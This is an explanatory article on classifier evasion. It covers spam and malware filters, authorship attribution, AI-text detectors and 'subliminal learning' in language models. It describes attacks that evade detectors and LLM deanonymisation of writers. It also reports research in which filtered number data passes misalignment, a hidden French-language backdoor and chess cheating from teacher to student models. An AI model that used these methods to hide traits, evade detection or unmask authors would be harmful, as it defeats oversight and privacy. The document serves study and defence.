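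The attack also works better against some filters than others. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. The SpamBayes filter labelled 943 of them legitimate and was unsure about the other 57, while the CRM114 filter caught all 1,000. They suggest that CRM114 may have responded to suspicious sequences of words, which the added words can create. The test used only one original message, and critics objected that the message lacked most of the header information filters normally use.

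Filters can adapt too. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well against added words. Disguised spellings can help a filter, because people writing ordinary email have little reason to disguise a word. When POPFile finds such a disguise, it adds a marker to its list of words. In *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier*, Graham-Cumming credits markers of this kind, along with better code for reading email, with raising POPFile's accuracy above 99.8%.

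Poisoning a filter's training data was much less efficient than adding words to spam. In 2006 Graham-Cumming sent a flood of spam messages, each containing one made-up word, to a filter that retrained on its own decisions. This lowered the share of spam containing any given real spam word, and so lowered that word's weight. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 extra messages to deliver 101 additional pieces of spam.

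### What a malware classifier measures

The most direct way to tell whether a program is malicious is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and record what it does. Running every file this way takes too long, so many detectors examine files without running them.

EMBER, a widely used set of measurements for Windows programs, includes a file's general properties, header details, section layout, imported system functions, and statistics on its bytes and text. Detectors for Android apps often record which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026, *More Is Never Less*). PDFrate, a classifier for PDF files, uses the counts, lengths and positions of objects inside the file, along with details such as its author and creation date. Hidost, another PDF classifier, checks which of 6,087 structural paths the file contains.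 A path gives an object's place in the file's internal tree, much as a folder path gives a document's place on a disk.

Spam and malware filters measure many features that most people never look at, and few of these features describe anything harmful. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) explain in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that malicious files in a training set tend to differ from harmless ones in many ways unrelated to the attack. For example, a PDF made to exploit a bug in the reader's software does not need pages worth reading, so the number of pages can help a classifier tell the two kinds apart, although having few pages harms nobody. An attacker can change such a feature, called a shortcut, without affecting what the file does.

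### Five hundred PDFs

Xu and colleagues tested the classifiers PDFrate and Hidost with a program that made random changes to malicious PDFs. The program ran each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still made the same malicious network contacts, then kept altering the versions that the classifier scored as less suspicious. The method relied only on the classifier's scores and rough knowledge of the kinds of features it measured.

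In one experiment, a program started with 500 malicious files that the classifiers PDFrate and Hidost both detected. For every file, it found a working version that PDFrate labelled harmless and one that Hidost labelled harmless. Defeating PDFrate took about a week on an ordinary desktop computer. In one case, just adding harmless pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

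Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But they assumed that attackers could only add content, since removing anything might break the file. Xu's program could also delete and replace objects, because the sandbox showed which changes did not break the file.

The attacker in this experiment had some advantages, because the classifier returned an exact score every time and never adapted to the attempts. But Hidost was doing badly even before the attack. It detected only 502 of the 1,384 working malicious files the researchers considered, although it had been more than 99.9% accurate in its developers' tests.

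### A single irrelevant feature

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* that one unnecessary feature is enough to make an accurate classifier easy to fool. They compare the classifier with an "oracle", which determines the correct answer. The oracle is a person for photographs and can be a sandbox for a PDF. A feature is unnecessary if the oracle does not use it.

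Suppose a necessary feature n is +1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones, and an unnecessary feature u normally has the same value. A classifier that labels a file malicious when n + u is positive labels every ordinary file correctly. An attacker leaves n at +1 and changes u to −3. The sum is now −2, so the classifier labels the file harmless, although it is as malicious as before. More training on ordinary files would not reveal the problem, because the classifier already makes no mistakes on them.

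In Wang and colleagues' theory, leaving out a necessary feature makes a classifier less accurate but does not expose it to this attack. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every file the same answer is impossible to fool but useless. They conclude that security engineers are wrong to assume that adding features always helps.

The proof assumes the attacker can change the unnecessary feature, u, as much as they need to. If u can only be +1 or −1 and the classifier computes 2n + u, a malicious file still scores at least +1 and the attack fails. So a single unnecessary feature is dangerous only if it has enough weight or can vary widely. But a detector that reads files without running them may use thousands of such features, and an attacker can change many at once.

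*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that used 76 yes-or-no features to label programs as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 53% when an attacker could change one feature, and to 42% when the attacker could change four. The classifier was weak to begin with, and the test altered the recorded features without checking that a working program could have them.

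### Thirty Windows detectors

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, July 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors, all trained on the same files from 2017 or earlier. It reports each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

The robustness score is the share of altered malicious programs that a detector still caught, averaged over the different sizes of change. The programs were altered by overwriting parts that Windows ignores or by inserting content, sometimes megabytes of it.

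| Detector | What it reads | F1 on files from the training period | F1 on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | EMBER measurements | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file converted to a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The four classifiers perform almost equally well on files from the training period. When attackers alter malware to evade detection, two still perform fairly well, but MalConv misses most of the altered malware and ResNet18 misses nearly all of it. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from an ordinary test.

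Ponte and colleagues conclude that measurements chosen by experts still work better than raw bytes. EmberGBDT, which uses such measurements, ranked first, but it was the only detector of its kind in the comparison, and BBDnn was almost as robust using raw bytes. Part of BBDnn's score may come from reading only the start of each file, because content inserted later in the file doesn't affect it. It would also miss malicious code there.

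EmberGBDT's score fell about as much on the later files as it did under the attacks, although nobody had altered those files to fool it. The later files came from a different collection, so time alone may not explain the drop.

Many of the 30 were versions of these detectors with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Such a guarantee is of limited use when an attacker can add megabytes to a file. One method splits a file into chunks, classifies each and takes a majority vote, so changing a few chunks cannot alter the result. This method reduced BBDnn's robustness score from 0.79 to 0.58 and MalConv's from 0.18 to 0.11. It raised the score of a third detector, NGramConv, from 0.06 to 0.15, but lowered its F1 from 0.98 to 0.93. The true robustness of these versions may be lower than their scores, because the researchers tested them only with files altered to fool other detectors.

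### Scores that can only rise

Adversarial training has a similar difficulty, because an engineer has to choose a maximum size for the changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the size of a change hardly matters to a malware writer, who only needs the program to keep working. Some engineers therefore design defences around which changes are difficult to make.

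Filters can use features that are hard for attackers to change. Header details are easy to edit, but the order in which a program's instructions can run is harder to alter without breaking the program. To extract that order, a filter must translate the file back into instructions, which takes longer than reading the header and sometimes fails.

Another option is a monotone detector, whose score can never fall when a file gains a feature. This helps because adding something to a program is usually less likely to break it than removing something, so attackers prefer to add. In the spam example, a monotone filter would give each of the ten harmless words a weight of 0 instead of −0.5, and the message would stay at +4 however many of them the sender added. The drawback is that harmless words no longer lower the score of legitimate email either. A doctor's letter that mentions a drug often named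 in spam would also stay at +4, however ordinary the rest of it was.

Herzog and colleagues report that an earlier monotone malware detector lost about 13% of its detection rate this way, which its developers considered a trade-off for security. Herzog and colleagues designed their own Android detector, MalSets, to avoid most of that loss. It converts the name of each of an app's features into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest value at each position across all the lists, and adds up these values using weights that are never negative.

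Suppose a suspicious permission produces the numbers 3 and 1, and both weights are 1, so the app scores 4. The attacker adds a harmless feature that produces 0.5 and 2. The largest values in the two positions are now 3 and 2, so the score rises to 5. Adding more features cannot lower either maximum.

The researchers trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five kinds of attack made MalSets miss a malicious app it had originally detected, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. Under attack, it had the highest F1 score of all the detectors, and without an attack it performed about as well as the best of them.

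Robustness against additions no longer seems to require a large loss of detection. But some of the improvement may come from the extra information MalSets receives. Most of the rival detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, which covered only about 28% of the features in a typical app, while MalSets can use any named feature.

If a malicious app differs from a harmless one only in lacking some feature, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. For the same reason, a legitimate developer who adds a function to an app can raise its suspicion score but never lower it.

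The guarantee also covers only added features. Herzog and colleagues left out attacks that remove or disguise features, though they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible. Hidost's developers had also tested only additions, and Xu's program then defeated Hidost with changes that included deletions and replacements. Removing a suspicious feature from an Android app is harder when the app needs that feature to do harm, but the tests of MalSets do not measure how much harder.

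## Recognising authors and machine-written text

A program that identifies a text's author can do better with words that reveal almost nothing about the subject, such as "by", "to" and "upon", than with the topic words that spam filters mostly use, such as the names of drugs.

### Who wrote the Federalist Papers?

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians later agreed on who wrote most of them, but still disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words.

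Sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since their undisputed Federalist essays average 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, because a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. They avoided words like "war", which a writer uses more in an essay about the army than in one about voting.

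Suppose a disputed essay is 2,000 words long and never contains "upon". The expected count is 6 at Hamilton's rate and 1/3 at Madison's. If each man used the word at a constant rate, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or 72%, for Madison. The absence is therefore about 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay as if Hamilton did. Hamilton's rate varied somewhat between essays, though, so Mosteller and Wallace also fitted a distribution that allows for this. If his rate varied as much as their fit suggests, the ratio falls to about 30.

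No other word separates the two men so well, but several weaker clues can combine into strong evidence. Ten independent words that each favoured Madison by 2 to 1 would together favour him by about 1,000 to 1. In one analysis, the researchers multiplied each word's rate of use by a weight and added up the results, much as a spam filter does. They chose the words and weights using about half the texts of known authorship and checked them on the other half.

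Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. Time, reporting the result in 1962, asked whether Hamilton might have written them and Madison edited them, crossing out "upon" wherever he found it. That would explain the missing "upon", but Madison would also have had to shift the rates of many other words toward his own usage. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* raises other doubts, including the small number of undisputed Madison essays and the effect of later editing on the counts. However, the historian Douglass Adair had already attributed all 12 to Madison on historical grounds, so the historical and statistical evidence agree.

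Someone reading Hamilton encounters "upon" about once every 330 words and skips over it because it adds so little meaning. Even a reader who suspected a difference between authors would have to count. According to *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025), Mosteller and Wallace cut a printed copy into single words, and Mosteller later admitted that he had underestimated how hard they would be to count. Writers don't usually keep track of these words either. They can avoid "upon" once somebody points it out, but changing how often they use dozens of such words at once is much harder.

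### One text and no list of suspects

Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidate authors and plenty of writing by both. Methods like theirs get much worse with more candidates, a shorter disputed text or smaller samples of known writing, as *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* points out.

Large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, have overcome some of these limits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' identities, so the model could not have memorised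 the answers. Giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews.

The model has to be familiar with a writer to identify them. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, but 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. On the discussion site Reddit, it named the account behind 31% of recent comments, and 69% of those from accounts that had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year. On public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were correct, so someone trying to unmask writers could ignore answers below that level.

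Much of this evidence is the kind that Mosteller and Wallace tried to exclude. Among published reviews, the model correctly identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. In another test, a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, had to name two researchers who work on the problem in a recent paper. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. When it received the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. The subject alone reveals a lot. The full text adds citations and technical detail as well as style, so the test does not show how much style contributes.

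### How predictable is each word?

Programs that detect machine-written text use two main signals. The first is how predictable each word is. A language model reads the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. A detector can look up the probabilities p₁, p₂, … of the words that actually follow and combine them into the text's perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

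If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if each word had been a choice among three equally likely words. If the last word is more surprising, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the perplexity rises to about 6.3.

Language models tend to produce words to which they assign high probability, so their writing usually has low perplexity, meaning that a model can predict it easily. Plain or conventional writing by people usually does too, so some detectors use additional measures. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much perplexity varies across a text, and Binoculars, a free one, compares the probabilities given by different models.

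The second signal comes from training a classifier on texts labelled as human or machine-written. Pangram, another commercial detector, works this way. Its makers repeatedly look for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it on those as well.

Function words also help to identify machine-written text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 comments that Japanese people had submitted to their government with 350 written by seven language models. A classifier given only the rates of function words and grammatical patterns classified 99.8% of the texts correctly. The texts were all public comments and the models had simple instructions, so the task was probably easier than most real ones.

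### Accuracy on recent models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors of machine-written text. It used passages by well-known writers that predated ChatGPT, and passages generated by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine text missed, simple request | Machine text missed, imitating a writer |
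|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 0.3% | 18% |

No false alarms in 495 passages could still mean a true rate of about 0.6%, but larger tests suggest that the best detectors do better. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine-written text. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found that a later version of the detector caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only written instructions, also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

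These figures describe fairly long English texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Commercial detectors lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*. In the study of web pages, Pangram caught only 71% of machine-written texts in languages other than English.

Mixed texts are harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what should count as machine-written. One collection that Desai and colleagues used includes human texts in which a machine changed a median of 2% of the words. They count even these as machine-written, while Pangram has a higher threshold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram has a high false-alarm rate under some definitions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found about ten times as many false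 alarms when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted as accusations.

### What readers notice

Zaitsu's team also showed 403 people one of the human comments and one from each of the seven models. When undecided answers are left out, people recognised the machine-written texts 51% of the time and the human one 49%, which is no better than guessing. Because there was only one text from each source, the differences between models may reflect the particular texts rather than the models.

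*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that experience with language models makes a large difference to how well people recognise machine-written text. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the articles written by GPT-4o, but they also flagged 52% of the human articles. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

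The researchers had noticed one frequent user who did very well, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who all did well on the first set too. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though five is a small group and the text they judged came from 2024 models. Nobody had trained the five or told them which answers were right, but ophthalmologists who practised telling men's retinas from women's reached only about 66% even with feedback. The signs of machine writing are easier to learn, probably because many of them are words and phrases that a reader can recognise one at a time.

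In their explanations, the frequent users most often cited vocabulary (53% of explanations), sentence structure (36%), and grammar and punctuation (25%). They recognised particular words that models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word and took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, though people make more mistakes than models do. Even the frequent users missed some simple clues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only one of the five frequent users noticed.

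Classifiers use some of the same evidence as people. The people in Zaitsu's survey mentioned conjunctions and punctuation marks, which the successful classifier also counted, but they presumably did not know what rates to expect. A perplexity score does not use a list of suspicious words, although a stock phrase will lower it because the next word is easy to guess.

It is harder to know what a trained network uses, even when it explains its answer in words. Desai and colleagues found that the explanations mostly cite known signs, such as hedged claims and a moral stated outright. But Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes also cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice.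 This suggests that the date did not decide most of its answers.

General-purpose models may have learned the task as people did, through exposure. In a sample of 860 texts, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly judged who wrote the text 55% of the time, while Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models improved partly because so much of the web text they train on is now machine-written.

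### Rewording a text

Rewording a text can preserve its meaning while changing the word choices and sentence patterns that detectors rely on. Russell and colleagues compared people and detectors on the same articles. A model had paraphrased some of these articles, and a newer model, o1-pro, had written others with instructions to avoid known signs of machine writing.

| Share of machine-written articles caught | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, disguised |
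|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five frequent users | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 7% |

Binoculars, which relies only on how predictable the text is, lost the most accuracy. As a group, the frequent users still caught every disguised article, perhaps because they also considered originality and whether the quotations sounded real. One of the five caught none, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. In Epoch AI's later test, imitating a particular writer worked best in scientific writing, where all three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the passages.

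Rewording hides a human author less reliably. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to disguise the writer's style without changing the content. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the writer fell from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers, where the subject and citations remained. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Claude, it attributed 32 correctly before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

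A writer can also imitate someone else's style to cast suspicion on them. When Desai's team gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, it wrote comments in that person's style. It later attributed at least one of two imitations to the real person for 45% of the 166 accounts it could already recognise. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so another model or a human reader might make this mistake less often.

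### Second-language writers

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that the magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether a machine had written it and was widely mocked. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Most people accused of using AI to write are students. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they regularly used AI detectors.

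The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning their wording was easy to predict. Someone with a limited vocabulary has fewer unexpected words to choose from, so a detector that relies on predictability can mistake their writing for a machine's.

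The finding still holds for some detectors but not others. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. One of the researchers works for the company. Four detectors based on simple measures of predictability flagged almost every manuscript, while Binoculars flagged almost none.

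This shows that a detector can avoid flagging second-language writing. It does not show that detectors with many false alarms are biased against such writing, because they might flag native speakers just as often, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers to compare. It did have versions of the same manuscripts edited by native speakers. If a detector were reacting to non-native English, editing should have reduced the false alarms. For one classifier, MAGE, they fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses predictability, they rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Detectors therefore differ in whether they penalise polished or unpolished English.

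The 61% figure therefore no longer describes detectors in general, and a bias that large is unlikely in the best commercial ones because their overall error rates are very low. But Epoch AI tested only well-known writers, and the overall rate from Desai and colleagues does not separate second-language writers from others, so a small group could still have a much higher error rate than the average.

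### How many accusations are false?

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged essays are human-written, which also depends on how many students cheat.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, consider an institution that accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. Suppose a university with this limit checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written, and its detector catches 97% of those. The detector flags 485 machine-written essays and 0.5% of the 9,500 human essays, or about 48. About 9% of the roughly 533 accusations are therefore false.

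If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, the detector would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 50, so a third of the accusations would be false. The table gives the share of false accusations for other rates, still assuming that the detector catches 97% of machine-written essays.

| False-alarm rate | 1% of essays machine-written | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
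| 0.5% | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| 4% | 80% | 44% | 14% |

The first rate is close to the best results in the large tests, and the last is about what Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai. It also matters whether a rate applies to whole essays or single sentences. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, has given a false-alarm rate of 4% per sentence, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*. If the errors were independent, a human-written essay of 30 sentences would have a 71% chance of having at least one sentence flagged.

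Checking a flagged essay with a second detector reduces the risk less than multiplying the error rates would suggest, because detectors often make the same mistakes. All seven detectors in the 2023 study flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, but if their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3. False alarms transfer between detectors much as adversarial examples do between image classifiers. A student whose natural style resembles a machine's may also set off the same detector again with the next essay. Earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay would give a teacher evidence that does not depend on the student's style.

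## Number sequences that pass on a model's traits

Detectors recognise machine-written text by statistical patterns typical of the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a second model trained on such text can acquire the first model's other traits as well as its writing patterns, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. *Nature* published their results in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

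AI companies often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, a process called distillation. They commonly filter the teacher's text first to remove anything unwanted. Cloud's team tested whether filtering is enough to keep the teacher's unwanted traits from passing to the student.

### From owls to numbers and back

The researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue short lists of numbers and threw away every answer that broke a strict format, which left only lists such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, by continuing its training on those lists.

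The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave that answer 12% of the time. The control was needed because any extra training might change a model's answers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with cats on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The model named cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers and 91.1% after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

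Cloud's team got the same effect with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems instead of numbers. They also used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists, and kept only correct maths solutions with nothing harmful in the reasoning. The students still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who had had enough of their husband.

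Part of the owl result is probably a general tendency for the student to say "owl" more often, whatever the question. In the online discussion of the paper by Cloud and colleagues, a reader who had repeated the experiment reported that the student also named owls as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. But this tendency can't easily explain the harmful answers, which share no single word.

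### Searching the numbers for owls

Cloud and colleagues read many examples to check whether the filter had missed some hint of owls, and found nothing. They asked language models to identify the trait from the data, but the models could not do so reliably. They also put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. This should have revealed the trait if the lists contained a hint that a model could read, but it did not do so reliably either.

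A made-up example shows how a reader could miss a signal in the numbers. Suppose the original model writes a certain number in 1% of positions, and the owl instruction raises this to 1.1%. Nobody could notice the difference in a list of ten numbers. But in 10,000 such lists, the number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and chance would typically change the count by only about 32. A program could detect the excess by comparing these lists with lists the same model wrote without the instruction, but the comparison would not show that the excess had anything to do with owls.

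### A digit reader trained on noise

Cloud's team also produced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is much easier to analyse than a language model. The network had one output for each of the ten digits, plus a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained a teacher on labelled digits using only the digit outputs, then trained a student to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits even though its training included no digit images, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

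In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues used a different set-up and tested what the effect depends on.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
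| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the layer for the extra outputs can change | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the earlier layers can change | 73.1% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so a student with different starting weights learned nothing about digits. The last two rows show that the learning happens in the earlier layers, which all the outputs depend on. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, and so do the extra outputs. To match the extra outputs, the student has to change its own earlier layers in a similar way, which also improves its digit outputs.

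Noise worked better than real pictures of digits in these tests. Li and colleagues say this is because noise activates more of the network, so the extra outputs reveal more of what changed in the teacher.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. The simplest form of the argument, with one output and a squared-error loss, goes as follows.

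1. Both models start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step, d, which lowers its loss on the trait, for example on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl."
2. This step also changes the teacher's other outputs. Let g be the gradient of some unrelated output, which measures how fast that output changes with each weight. The output then changes by about g · d, which means multiplying each weight's change by its rate and adding up the results.
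3. The student, still at the starting weights, trains to close this gap. Its step is s = r(g · d)g, where r is a small positive number.
4. To find out whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two steps together: s · d = r(g · d)². A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's step.

Because d was the direction that lowered the loss on the owl sentence, the student's loss on that sentence also falls or stays the same.

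Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its tendency to output "owl" is a + b, and one of its number outputs is 2a − b. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1, so its owl tendency rises by 0.2 and its number output by 0.1. The student is trained to match the 0.1 rise in the number output. Following the gradient, it raises a by 0.04 and lowers b by 0.02. This also raises its owl tendency by 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's change, although nobody trained it on owls.

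In another model, the number output is b − 2a. To raise this output by 0.1, training lowers a by 0.04 and raises b by 0.02, so the owl tendency falls by 0.02. In a neural network, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so two networks with different starting weights usually differ as these two models do.

The theorem does not cover the owl experiment. It assumes that teacher and student each take a single small training step, that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly instead of text sampled from them, and that the data is unfiltered. It would also hold if the student's movement towards the teacher were practically zero. When a reader raised this point, one of the researchers replied that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone.

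Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each training step in the digit experiment with the direction that would most improve digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The student had learned to read digits through a slight bias that added up over training.

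### What changes inside a language model

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gave an early explanation for the owl numbers. A language model calculates probabilities for a huge vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal values, so words and numbers have to share those values. Raising the probability of "owl" can therefore raise the probability of certain numbers, and training a student to write those numbers can make "owl" more likely. This cannot be the full explanation, because later researchers found that the student still picked up the trait when they trained it only on other numbers.

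Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a broader change in the models' internal values. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its values in roughly one direction, called a steering vector, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's values in a similar direction. When the team removed this shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. They could also predict which traits would pass on by adding the vector to a model that hadn't been trained on the numbers. For four of the 16 animals they tried on Qwen, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences reached the student.

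However, a single vector does not seem to explain everything a student can learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, but the best steering vector the team found raised it only to 48.8%.

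The number sequences also transmitted a backdoor. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. In a third test, the teacher cheated in a chess game that it could not win honestly. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students trained on numbers from control teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

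The researchers trained the chess and French students on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which gave them more information than the numbers alone. Downloaded datasets usually contain only the text. This extra information is not always necessary, because letter counting passed on through text alone.

The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of 900 such tests with colours, animals and cities, some other answer gained more than the teacher's. A test that measures only the teacher's trait can therefore miss part of what the student has acquired.

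### A fragile effect

Models do not always pass on their traits. Cloud's team could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma. It found essentially no effect in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, for reasons that are still unknown.

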